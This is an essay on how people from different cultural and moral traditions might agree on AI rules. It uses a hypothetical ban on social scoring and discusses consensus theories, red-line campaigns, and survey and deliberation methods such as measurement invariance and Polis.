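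Communities can also suffer harms that no member could prevent alone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from about 2,500 people to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It keeps control of the recordings so that the community benefits from them. "Data is the last frontier of colonization," Keoni Mahelona, the Native Hawaiian technologist who helped lead the project, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. If enough speakers each agreed to sell an hour of their voice, an outside company could control tools for a language that belongs to everyone who speaks it.

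This is a strong objection to a list of purely individual rights, but a weaker one to human rights as a whole. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) examines human rights that protect culture and development. According to a summary by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, it warns that AI affects how others use communities' intellectual property and how people take part in culture. The UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives peoples a right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The four states that voted against it were rich Western countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), although all of them later endorsed it.

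### How defenders of human rights reply

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose human rights as a common basis for AI ethics and consider four objections.

- **Human rights leave things out, such as collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth.** They accept this. Their claim is that human rights cover a set of especially important moral demands, so that respecting them is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.
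- **Moral norms vary between cultures.** They borrow the idea of "relative universality" from the political scientist Jack Donnelly. Modern states and markets threaten people in similar ways almost everywhere, and human rights are a minimal response that many cultures can support. Communities can add to this baseline.
- **Human rights are parochial, or a new form of imperialism.** Western states have indeed used them selectively. But anticolonial movements also used them against Western rule, Indigenous movements and protesters in the Arab Spring claimed them, and people from the global South helped to build the institutions that enforce them.
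- **Human rights ignore animals and the rest of nature.** They reply that other things matter too, but that AI researchers in particular need to pay more attention to people. They cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software, which found that few of them seriously discussed why the bias was harmful, or to whom.

The reply about imperialism is the most convincing, because it depends on what people outside the West have done with human rights, not on where the idea came from. It still doesn't give those people more influence over the next set of AI principles. The replies about collective goods and nature avoid the objections by treating human rights as only part of ethics. Cansu Canca (2019), in *Human Rights and AI Ethics*, similarly calls replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration a shortcut. If human rights are only part of ethics, we also need to know what to do when a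 right conflicts with something that isn't a human right, such as the survival of a language.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also complicate the idea that the West uses human rights to export its values through AI. They looked at 138 papers and abstracts from a leading conference on fairness in AI, and found only one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship. Researchers had mostly drawn on American civil rights law, and so had studied race and gender far more than religion or language, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights lists all four. For someone facing religious discrimination from software, human rights would be a less parochial standard than American civil rights law.

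### Harmony and being "harmonized"

People who value harmony disagree about what it permits. Li (2020), in *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, discusses the story of the minister Yan Zi and his soup. The duke of Qi boasted of his harmony with another minister, Ju, who agreed with everything the duke said. Yan Zi replied that this was like seasoning water with water. Li thinks Ju agreed out of fear and calls such a relationship domination.

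In what Li calls active harmony, people engage with one another, adjust to one another's differences, and each get what they are due. They don't have to be equal in rank, but a subordinate must be able to object. In passive harmony, they leave one another alone, like neighbouring villages that hear each other's roosters but never visit. Either is better than domination, which may look just as peaceful from outside. In *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement*, the philosopher David Wong finds a similarity between the Confucian ideal and the religious pluralism of the Indian emperor Ashoka.

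Chinese internet users also use "harmony" to refer to censorship. After Hu Jintao's leadership adopted the slogan "harmonious society", people began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonized", according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. They also joked about "river crabs", because the Chinese word for "river crab" sounds like the word for "harmony". China Digital Times describes critics who say the government created an appearance of harmony by suppressing whatever the Party disliked.

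Li agrees with these critics about the abuse, and mentions the same slang. He thinks the greatest challenge to the ideal today is that people confuse domination with harmony. One could reply that the ideal invites this abuse, because somebody has to judge whether the whole is harmonious, and that is usually the most powerful person. Li partly concedes the point. Confucius could only hope for a kind king, but Li writes that Confucians in a democratic era need democratic means to prevent domination.

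If so, harmony in Li's sense depends on protections that look a lot like individual rights. Suppose residents complain on a local forum about a factory polluting the river, and moderation software removes their angry posts because such posts lead to quarrels. The forum becomes calmer but, on Li's account, less harmonious, because the factory's owners no longer have to answer anyone. The residents need to be able to speak without punishment and to challenge deletions. Those protections would not be enough for active harmony, though, because the owners could still ignore them.

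Angle (2013), in *Contemporary Confucian and Islamic Approaches to Democracy and Human Rights*, describes both traditions as internally divided over democracy and human rights. An official who cites "Confucian values" to justify an AI rule is therefore taking a side in a dispute among Confucians.

### Questions to ask about a cultural claim

When someone defends an AI rule by appealing to culture, it helps to ask who is speaking. Te Hiku Media is a Māori organisation, and thousands of speakers chose to contribute to its project, so it has some standing to say how people should treat recordings of the Māori language. A minister who describes what citizens value has less standing, particularly if citizens can't safely disagree. This applies to Western governments too. An American official who rejects AI rules in the name of liberty should have to explain why Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's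 experiment preferred safety and government control.

It also matters who makes the sacrifice. People may give something up for the sake of their own tradition, as Te Hiku does when it forgoes money for its recordings. An appeal to cultural difference deserves more suspicion when the people making it gain while others, such as a religious minority or the lowest-ranked child in a class, lose out.

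Dissenters also need to be able to object in public, appeal to someone independent and, where possible, refuse to take part, without losing a job or going to prison. If they can't, we can learn little about people's values from their agreement, just as the duke could learn little about Ju's values from Ju's agreement.

The case of the Chinese roadside screens that shame jaywalkers supports both answers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, ordinary people in China, and not only officials, rated the screens as fairly acceptable. But the shaming harms the people shown and their families, and some of the people shown have done nothing wrong. In 2018 a system in Ningbo displayed Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large appliance company, as a jaywalker because its camera had photographed an advertisement with her face on a passing bus. The police admitted the mistake and deleted the record. Even if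 most people in the city approve of public shaming, someone less famous needs a way to get the same correction.

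## What kind of agreement is possible between people who reason differently?

Someone who cares about privacy and someone who cares about harmony could both want a city to switch off the roadside screens that shame jaywalkers. They would agree about what to do and disagree about why. Philosophers and lawyers have described several forms that such an agreement can take. The forms are easier to compare if we apply them all to one rule, so suppose negotiators from many countries are considering this ban:

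> No public authority may use AI to combine people's conduct in unrelated parts of life into a general score, or treat anyone better or worse because of such a score.

The negotiators need to define "social scoring", the phrase in UNESCO's Recommendation, because people understand it differently. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) write that Western commentators often imagine China's social credit system as a single platform that rates all 1.4 billion citizens. The paper describes separate schemes, in which financial institutions give most of the scores and many measures target fraud and corruption in local government. A ban written with a single national platform in mind might not cover these schemes.

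### Three arguments for the ban

Suppose a city uses software to score its residents from 0 to 100. The score depends on unpaid bills, traffic offences, online posts and visits to ageing parents, and people with high scores get public housing sooner. The following arguments against the system use well-known ideas from each tradition, but some people in each tradition would reject the argument drawn from it.

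A defender of individual rights might start with a woman who waits longer for a flat because sharing an angry post lowered her score. The post was legal, so the city is punishing her for using a freedom it should protect. Nobody has accused her of anything, so she has had no hearing. The city also had to collect records from her whole life to produce the score. She therefore has a claim against the city, even if scoring makes other residents behave better.

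A Confucian might start with *Analects* 2.3, where Confucius says that if a ruler leads people by regulations and punishments, they will stay out of trouble but have no sense of shame. If he leads them by virtue and ritual, they will have a sense of shame and correct themselves. By this reasoning, a man who visits his mother to raise his score is learning to collect points. The score also lets officials control people without setting a good example themselves. Confucians made similar complaints about the Legalists, a rival school that advised rulers to rely on rewards and punishments.

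An advocate of ubuntu might say that people become persons through one another, and that neighbours will use a score to decide whom to avoid, so those who most need help lose it. Their humiliation diminishes everyone, including residents with high scores. If a man has wronged his neighbours, he and they should repair the relationship, but the scoring system records the wrong against him in a database instead.

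### Where the arguments part

All three arguments reject the city's system. They give different answers when someone proposes an exception.

| Proposed exception | Rights argument | Confucian argument | Ubuntu argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents may volunteer for a score in return for cheaper bus fares | Probably allow it | Oppose paying people to be good | Ask what happens to those who refuse or score badly |
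| A village agrees to keep a register of good and bad deeds | Allow it only if each person can refuse | Perhaps allow it, if members use it to improve | Perhaps allow it, if it helps people make amends |
| The police score everyone to find likely attackers | Require proof that nothing less intrusive would work | Perhaps allow it, if the officials are trustworthy | Perhaps allow it in grave danger, but give people a way to clear their names |

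Consent matters most to the rights argument. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor points out in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996) that the holder of a right can normally waive it. If protection against scoring is the woman's right, she can apparently give it up in exchange for a bus pass.

However, voluntary scoring can put pressure on people who don't volunteer. Suppose five applicants for a flat have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can choose whether to show theirs. The housing office assumes that each silent applicant has the average score of the silent group. If everyone stays silent, the office assumes 50 for each, so the applicants with 90 and 70 gain by showing their scores. The remaining three average 30, so the one with 50 also gains. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 shows theirs as well, and the office can work out that the fifth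 applicant has the lowest score. Staying silent no longer protects that person, even though nobody forced them to reveal anything. A defender of rights could therefore decide that nobody should be able to waive this protection.

Confucian history includes something like the village register. In the eleventh century the scholar Lü Dajun drew up a compact whose members joined voluntarily, encouraged one another's good conduct, corrected one another's faults and kept records of both. The philosopher Zhu Xi later revised and promoted it. A Confucian could admire the compact and oppose the city's score without contradiction, because the compact's members knew one another and wanted to improve. But a government could cite the compact as a precedent for scoring.

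Someone has to decide when the exception for public safety applies. A rights advocate would want an independent court. A Confucian might prefer a conscientious official who knows the people involved, and an advocate of ubuntu might want the community to take part, including the person under suspicion.

### The same rule for different moral reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can last when its citizens will never agree on religion and morality. His answer, set out most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. A government would be keeping only a truce if it supported the scoring ban because foreign companies own the best software, then started scoring its citizens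 as soon as it had software of its own.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applies Rawls's idea to the values that AI systems should follow. He argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem, because many reasonable people would still reject it, and building it into AI would impose it on them. He therefore looks for principles for AI that people with different beliefs can each endorse without agreeing about morality as a whole.

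Gabriel argues that societies could start with their own principles of justice but would need more, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent groups still come into conflict with one another, and AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet. His main candidate for a global consensus is human rights, which writers have defended from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points.

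Gabriel observes, however, that human rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. The scoring ban is of the first kind. It would stop the city from using residents' general conduct to allocate flats, but the city would still have to decide who gets one when there aren't enough for everyone.

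ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues attribute to Pak-Hang Wong the objection that a principle everyone can accept may be too thin to guide anyone. They reply that support from several traditions makes a norm more robust, provided that each tradition has substantial moral reasons and none is forcing its values on the others. This reply is good for compulsory scoring, where all three arguments support a ban. It is much weaker for voluntary scoring, where a ban might depend on one or two of them. An overlapping consensus on banning only compulsory scoring is therefore more plausible than one on the whole rule.

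### Norms without a shared language of rights

Taylor wrote his paper for a workshop in Bangkok, during the debate over "Asian values". He hoped that civilisations could agree on norms of conduct "while disagreeing on why they were the right norms". He compares this "unforced consensus" to Rawls's overlapping consensus, but questions whether the norms have to take the form of rights.

Taylor divides the Western tradition of rights into a kind of law, which gives people claims they can help to enforce, and a philosophy, which gives the individual and consent a central place. A society might adopt one without the other, though he suspects that both would need changes. He also distinguishes saying that it is wrong to kill someone from saying that the person has a right to life. Both forbid the killing, but a right also gives the person some control over the protection.

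Negotiators could write the scoring ban as a duty on officials or as a right of citizens. If officials have a duty not to score citizens, a volunteer's consent makes no difference, but she may have to rely on an inspector to enforce the rule. If every citizen has a right not to be scored, she can go to court, but she may also be able to give up the right in exchange for a bus pass. A third version could give officials a duty that nobody can waive, and meet the rights advocate's main need by letting anyone affected complain to an independent body.

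An agreement isn't unforced if powerful parties decide what counts as common ground. Human Rights Dialogue's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports an objection from Donald Emmerson, another workshop participant, that authoritarian states leave people little room to reach such a consensus. A Confucian who opposed official scoring might have to keep quiet, and the negotiators would then hear only from Confucians who supported it. Participants also said that excluding whole social groups would defeat the purpose of building a consensus, and a few thought that human rights work best in a participatory democracy. These standards can be used to judge a consensus, but they don't enable silenced people to take part in one.

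Companies also have power over the outcome. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. People interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that structural inequalities affect who takes part in governing AI, and that widely used ethical frameworks assume particular cultural ideas of harm and fairness.

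ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that outsiders have changed what powerful actors do. Scientists helped governments cooperate to protect the ozone layer. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. These examples show that pressure can work, but Google's employees work inside the AI industry. People in a country that only imports scoring software have much less influence over the company that makes it than its employees do.

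### Agreeing on the case and leaving the theory open

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Judges may agree that a tenant should win a case without settling what makes a law just. Rawls's citizens each support a principle from within their own moral view, but people can reach Sunstein's kind of agreement without having worked out a moral view at all. A finance minister could support the scoring ban only because the software costs too much.

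*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies this idea to a dispute within AI policy. Some researchers worry mainly about harms that AI already causes, and others about the long-term dangers of more advanced systems. Both groups could support rules that protect people from hidden manipulation, for example, even though one worries about today's advertising and the other about a future government that makes its own values permanent. The paper recommends this kind of agreement when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

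ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues make a similar argument about cultures. They think misunderstandings undermine trust between East Asia and the West more than people usually suppose, and that real disagreements about values need not prevent practical cooperation. Countries need common rules for military AI that could escalate a conflict and for systems that one region builds and another uses, but not for everything. Healthcare may need regional rules, because cultures can weigh its trade-offs differently. A score that a city develops for itself affects mainly its own residents, so the case for a global rule grows stronger when companies start to export the software.

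ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a practical agreement that didn't require a shared philosophy. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The treaty shows that governments with different philosophies can agree on a ban, though such an agreement may not include the governments whose behaviour it is meant to change.

Stix and Maas identify three weaknesses in their own proposal. An incompletely theorised agreement can be brittle, because the parties haven't explored where their agreement ends. If private landlords began to share scores for their tenants' conduct, the rights advocate would want to extend the ban, but the finance minister would have no reason to care. Such an agreement is also a stopgap, and adopting it too early could end a discussion that might have led to a better policy.

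The third weakness is vague wording. People may think they have agreed on a policy when they have agreed only on a phrase such as "responsible AI". Gabriel asks whether the words in AI principles are "placeholders" that hide disagreement, as "fairness" does in many national texts. Stix and Maas call an agreement on vague principles the worst of both worlds, because it makes disagreement harder to discuss and leads to no action.

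Their remedy is to tie the agreement to specific policies. For the scoring ban, delegates could decide some test cases before approving the text, such as a bank that uses debts to predict repayment, an airline that bars passengers who have attacked its crew, and the volunteers with bus passes. If they disagree about the bus passes, they can explicitly exclude voluntary schemes. The rule would be narrower, but a government couldn't later claim that everyone had understood it differently.

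### A minimum with room for local choices

Governments can also agree on a minimum and leave each state some choice in how to apply it. The European Court of Human Rights calls this choice a margin of appreciation. *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) concerned a publisher convicted in Britain over a book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. The book circulated freely in several other European countries. The Court found no violation of free expression, because European countries had no uniform idea of morals and national authorities were better placed to judge local needs. But it said it could still review their decisions.

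The margin can be much narrower. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the Court ruled against Britain for indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Most other member states had chosen stricter limits, which left Britain less room to differ. The Court added that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. By the same reasoning, the first government to introduce AI scoring would need a particularly good justification.

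The scoring ban could work this way. Every state would have to prohibit compulsory general scores, and none could make an exception for local tradition. Each state could choose whether to allow voluntary schemes and which penalties to impose on officials who break the rule. If most states later banned voluntary schemes too, a court might give the remaining states less freedom to allow them.

Letting each state choose how to apply a rule could make the rule meaningless. A state could, for example, call its social scoring system "public safety" and review that decision itself. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves much to each party's judgment. It doesn't ban social scoring, but it requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

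Defenders of the margin reply that it has limits. A state has to give reasons, an independent court checks them, and some rules, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions. This fairly describes the European system, although governments there sometimes delay or resist judgments. No court has similar authority over the whole world. To stop governments from setting their own limits, a global scoring ban with a margin of appreciation would need at least an independent body that could inspect the software and publish its findings.

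### Are prohibitions easier to agree on than ideals?

A ban seems to require less agreement than an ideal. The rights advocate, the Confucian and the advocate of ubuntu can all reject the city's score without agreeing on what a good city would be like. In September 2025 a coalition launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must not do, with robust enforcement. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the call's organisers, as saying that if nations can't yet agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do."

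More than 300 prominent people have signed the call for red lines on AI. They include Yi Zeng, who proposed the Harmonious AI Principles, and Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, so supporters of harmony and of human rights can sign the same text. But the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The signatories have therefore agreed only that there should be prohibitions, which is easier than agreeing on what to prohibit.

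The organisers report that the same six areas came up at each of the six workshops they held after the launch:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is promising, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already favour them, and agreeing on a topic is easier than agreeing on a rule. Social scoring is not one of the six, though the campaign lists it as a possible red line and says that all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a prohibition. That overstates what they did, because UNESCO's Recommendation isn't binding and says only that AI "should not" be used for social scoring. The United States was also not a member of UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation.

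Political support has grown since the launch. In September 2026 Türk asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Two weeks later, national leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. The call proposes mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). More than 27 heads of state and government had signed by 24 September, according to CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

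Governments have not agreed on a general set of red lines, and only a few weeks of 2026 remain. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That timetable would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

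Bans are hard to agree on when a powerful state wants to keep what others want to prohibit. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that 28 countries supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, and China wanted to ban the weapons' use but not their development. In 2026, Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a binding agreement, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). By contrast, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That limit is narrow, and both countries would be in danger if either ignored it.

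Many governments will sign a promise to promote ideals such as fairness or harmony because they can do so without stopping anything they already do, but the promise may change little. A scoring ban would require governments that use general scores to give them up, and would prevent others that want such scores from introducing them.

Countries that broadly agree on a prohibition can still fail to make it binding because they disagree about its limits. In the early 2000s, UN members broadly agreed that cloning people to produce babies should be banned, but some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and others refused. The negotiators gave up on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asked countries to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human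 dignity, so each government could decide which kinds of cloning that covered. Negotiators on social scoring could avoid the same result by banning compulsory scores first and leaving voluntary ones to a separate text.

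## How can common ground be found in practice?

Diplomats who negotiate a rule on AI mostly hear from one another. They could find out whether people in their countries could accept the rule by asking them to describe harms in their own words, having them discuss the trade-offs, looking for statements that all sides support, and then testing the resulting principles on real AI systems. Researchers have tried all of these steps. Some of the results have changed how companies train their models, but few have led to changes in the law.

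### Asking before offering a list

If a survey opens with a list of harms, people will mostly report the harms on that list. Starting with an open question is safer. Van Liemt and colleagues did this when they asked people what "culture" meant before showing them any categories. A committee drafting a rule about attention scores in schools might ask, "Tell me about a time when a school treated a child badly. Who was hurt, and who should have put it right?" The question doesn't mention AI, privacy or harmony, so people have to frame the risk themselves.

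Readers from each country should then sort the answers in the original language and write down their categories before they see anyone else's. If a mother says that a class ranking made her son lose face in front of his grandparents, a researcher who reads only an English translation might file it under privacy. Software can speed up the sorting, as it did for Anthropic with interviews in 70 languages, but speakers of each language should check a sample of the results.

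The committee can turn the resulting categories into fixed questions and translate them. In back-translation, one translator puts a question into the new language, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two versions. This catches plain mistakes, such as "harm" becoming "physical injury", but often misses what people associate with a word. The usual Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, sounds almost the same as an older word for a shameful secret, so people asked about privacy may think they are being asked whether they have something to hide. The second translator would still write "privacy", so the two versions would match. To find such problems, interviewers can ask a few people in each country to explain the question in their own words.

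How a survey is conducted can also create false differences between countries. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* used telephone interviews in most countries but online questionnaires in Germany and the United States. People may be less frank with an interviewer than online, so part of any gap between Germany and the countries surveyed by telephone could come from the difference in method.

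Open questions give people more freedom than fixed ones, but researchers still choose the first question, the languages and the final categories. The Google survey, for example, was in English in India and Nigeria, which excluded people there who don't read English. UNESCO's 2020 consultation comes closest to an example of open answers changing a global text on AI, but participants were responding to values that UNESCO's experts had already listed, and the same experts decided what to revise.

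### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group compared. Suppose researchers want to measure parents' worry about AI in schools and ask how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I would complain if the school scored my child's attention." A simple model of the answers is

answer = *a* + *b* × worry

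where worry runs from 0 to 5, *a* is the answer of a parent who isn't worried at all, and *b* is how much the answer rises with each extra point of worry. In Country X, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. In Country Y, parents fear that a complaint would make trouble for their child, so *a* is 1 and *b* is only 0.5. A parent whose worry is 4 answers 6 in Country X and 3 in Country Y. The survey makes the second parent look much calmer, but it has really measured how safe it is to complain.

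If only *a* differs, researchers can't compare average worry in the two countries, but they can still compare how strongly worry correlates with age in each. If *b* differs too, they can't make either comparison. To check whether *a* or *b* differs, they ask several questions about the same worry and test whether one set of values for *a* and *b* fits the answers from every country. They can then rewrite or drop any question that doesn't fit. They can't run this test on a poll that measures nervousness about AI with a single statement, as the AI Monitor does.

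Researchers often report a different check: whether people's answers to the questions in a scale correlate with each other. Carroll and colleagues did this for four questions about attitudes to AI and three about AI literacy, and both scales passed. But the answers can correlate well in every country even if the questions have a different *a* in each.

Anchoring vignettes are another way to compare answers. Each person rates their own situation and then some short, invented cases on the same scale. Suppose two parents both rate the cameras at their child's school 3 out of 5 for intrusiveness. They then rate a school whose camera only counts pupils at the gate, and another whose cameras record every face and score every pupil. One parent gives these schools 1 and 3, and the other gives them 3 and 5. So although both parents gave the same answer, the first thinks their school is as intrusive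 as the one that scores pupils, while the second thinks theirs is as intrusive as the one that only counts them.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues showed in 2004 how much this can matter. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what the government did. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years. But about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary person who had none. When the researchers compared each person's answer with their ratings of the imaginary cases, the order of the two countries reversed.

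Vignettes work only if everyone sees about the same amount of harm in each case, and people from different cultures may not. One parent might find the scoring cameras intrusive, while another might think they show that the teachers care. Correcting for this difference would remove what the committee wants to learn. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about facts, such as who can see the footage, separately from judgments. Because researchers choose the vignettes, people from each country should help to write them. Neither vignettes nor tests of invariance produce a rule by themselves, but they can stop negotiators from mistaking a difference in how people use a scale for a difference in values.

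### Short dialogues with many people

Survey answers may change after people hear someone disagree with them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public input into AI, therefore runs a series of online discussions called the Global Dialogues (unrelated to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance). According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. CIP recruits participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies.

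The discussions take place on a platform called Remesh. As *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains, participants first learn about an issue, then answer open questions and rate some of each other's answers. Nobody could rate a thousand answers, so software estimates how each person would have rated the rest. If Amina and Boris have agreed on nearly everything so far, and Boris likes an answer Amina hasn't seen, the software will probably predict that she would like it too. Participants then reflect on answers that represent different views.

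The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) held seven rounds of about 1,000 people each, the last with 1,022 participants in 65 countries. Its summary of the results, *How the World Lives with AI*, covers harms to both individuals and relationships. While 81% of participants saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73% wanted to actively discourage such attachment. China's rules on AI companions address the same danger, so a clause protecting children from emotional dependence might find support well beyond China. Of the participants, 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being, but 55% expected good jobs to become harder to find.

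Some figures from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) conflict. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of participants trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a statement very similar to the second one. It also reports more than 10,000 participants in six rounds, while *How the World Lives with AI* reports more than 6,000 in seven. CIP publishes the data, so anyone who wants to cite these figures in a negotiation can check them first.

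Research by one of CIP's own staff shows that its samples are far from representative of the world, although CIP describes them that way. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) score a sample by adding up the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population, halving the total, and subtracting the result from 1. If women are 50% of a population and 60% of a sample, the gaps for women and men are 10 points each, so the score is 0.9, which means that 10% of the sample would have to be replaced to match the population.

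The Global Dialogues score 0.99 for representativeness by gender and 0.83 by continent, but only 0.60 by country. When Hadfield and Konya divide people by country, gender and age together, the average score falls to 0.34, which means about two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different categories to match the population. A sample of 1,000 can't match 2,699 such categories perfectly, but a well-chosen one could score about 0.79. Researchers can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the estimates less precise and can't correct for groups with no participants.

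Large face-to-face surveys do no better on this index if they cover few countries. The World Values Survey and Afrobarometer, which polls African countries, both score below 0.22 on the most detailed categories. But the index doesn't measure internet access or interest in AI, so a 60-year-old Nigerian woman who does paid studies online counts towards the right category even though she may have little in common with her neighbours.

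The organisers also share control of the questions with interested parties, because AI companies, governments and charities can submit some. In *Democracy and AI*, CIP says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It doesn't name any rule or model that they changed as a result.

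### Longer deliberation with fewer people

Half an hour online is enough to react to other people's answers, but not to question an expert or work out a compromise. Other projects give participants much more time.

| Project | Participants | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Polls before and after discussion | AI chatbots |
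| Global AI Dialogues, 2024 | Laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany | Meetings of 3.5 or 6 hours | Generative AI in education, public services and the arts |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Small groups and questions to experts, online | AI agents |
| Global Civic Assembly, 2026 | 105 people from around the world | 14 online sessions of three hours | Food and climate |
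| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 people from all 27 EU states | Three sessions over three months | Democracy, including AI |

*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), which describes the meetings in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, argues that experts dominate AI policy and leave laypeople little space to share their experience. These three countries would be a good starting point for comparing how cultures frame AI risk, though the small groups that met there can't represent whole populations. The forum on chatbots described in CDDRL's *Science and Technology* had scientific samples in four countries, but none was in Africa or Asia.

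The Industry-Wide Forum covered cultural differences directly. It used Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the public reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both India and the United States preferred AI agents that adapt to a user's culture, and wanted them to ask about the user's norms instead of guessing from language or location. This agreement is unusually clear. If an agent asked first, the eldest child with a job offer abroad would not get advice based on a stereotype of their country.

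Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise the forum, which was about their own products. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that academics and civil society groups, including CIP, checked the briefing material for balance. That guards against slanted information, but a company can still keep an awkward subject off the agenda. In its account, Meta praises the results but does not name any product it changed because of them.

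Citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery and ask them to agree on recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience delivered 23 recommendations to the European Commission on 22 November 2026. AI was only one of the panel's subjects, and after two weeks it is too early to judge whether the recommendations will change any rules. National assemblies can go into more detail. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland who made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. These proposals don't show whether people in Lagos or Seoul would also have started with privacy.

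Campaigners want a similar body for the whole world. Patel and Wilson (2025) argued in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that it would bring missing public voices into the debate. The Global Civic Assembly shows that the format is feasible. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how local organisations helped find the members and supported them throughout, with working groups arranged by time zone. Members gave 42 hours each, which is hard for people who work long days or look after children unless someone pays and helps them.

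A good assembly can still have no effect if nobody has to respond to it. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies therefore asks those in charge of international AI governance to create "docking points" where they would consider the results of public deliberation. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still designing a toolkit that communities could use to hold assemblies. That leaves little time to collect the communities' views before the next UN Dialogue in May 2027.

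### Finding statements that every group supports

After a deliberation, organisers may have hundreds of proposals and need to know which ones have broad support. Counting votes favours whatever the largest group likes. Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions, instead ranks statements by how much support they get in every opinion group.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which participants write short statements and others vote agree, disagree or pass. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the participants into two to five groups.

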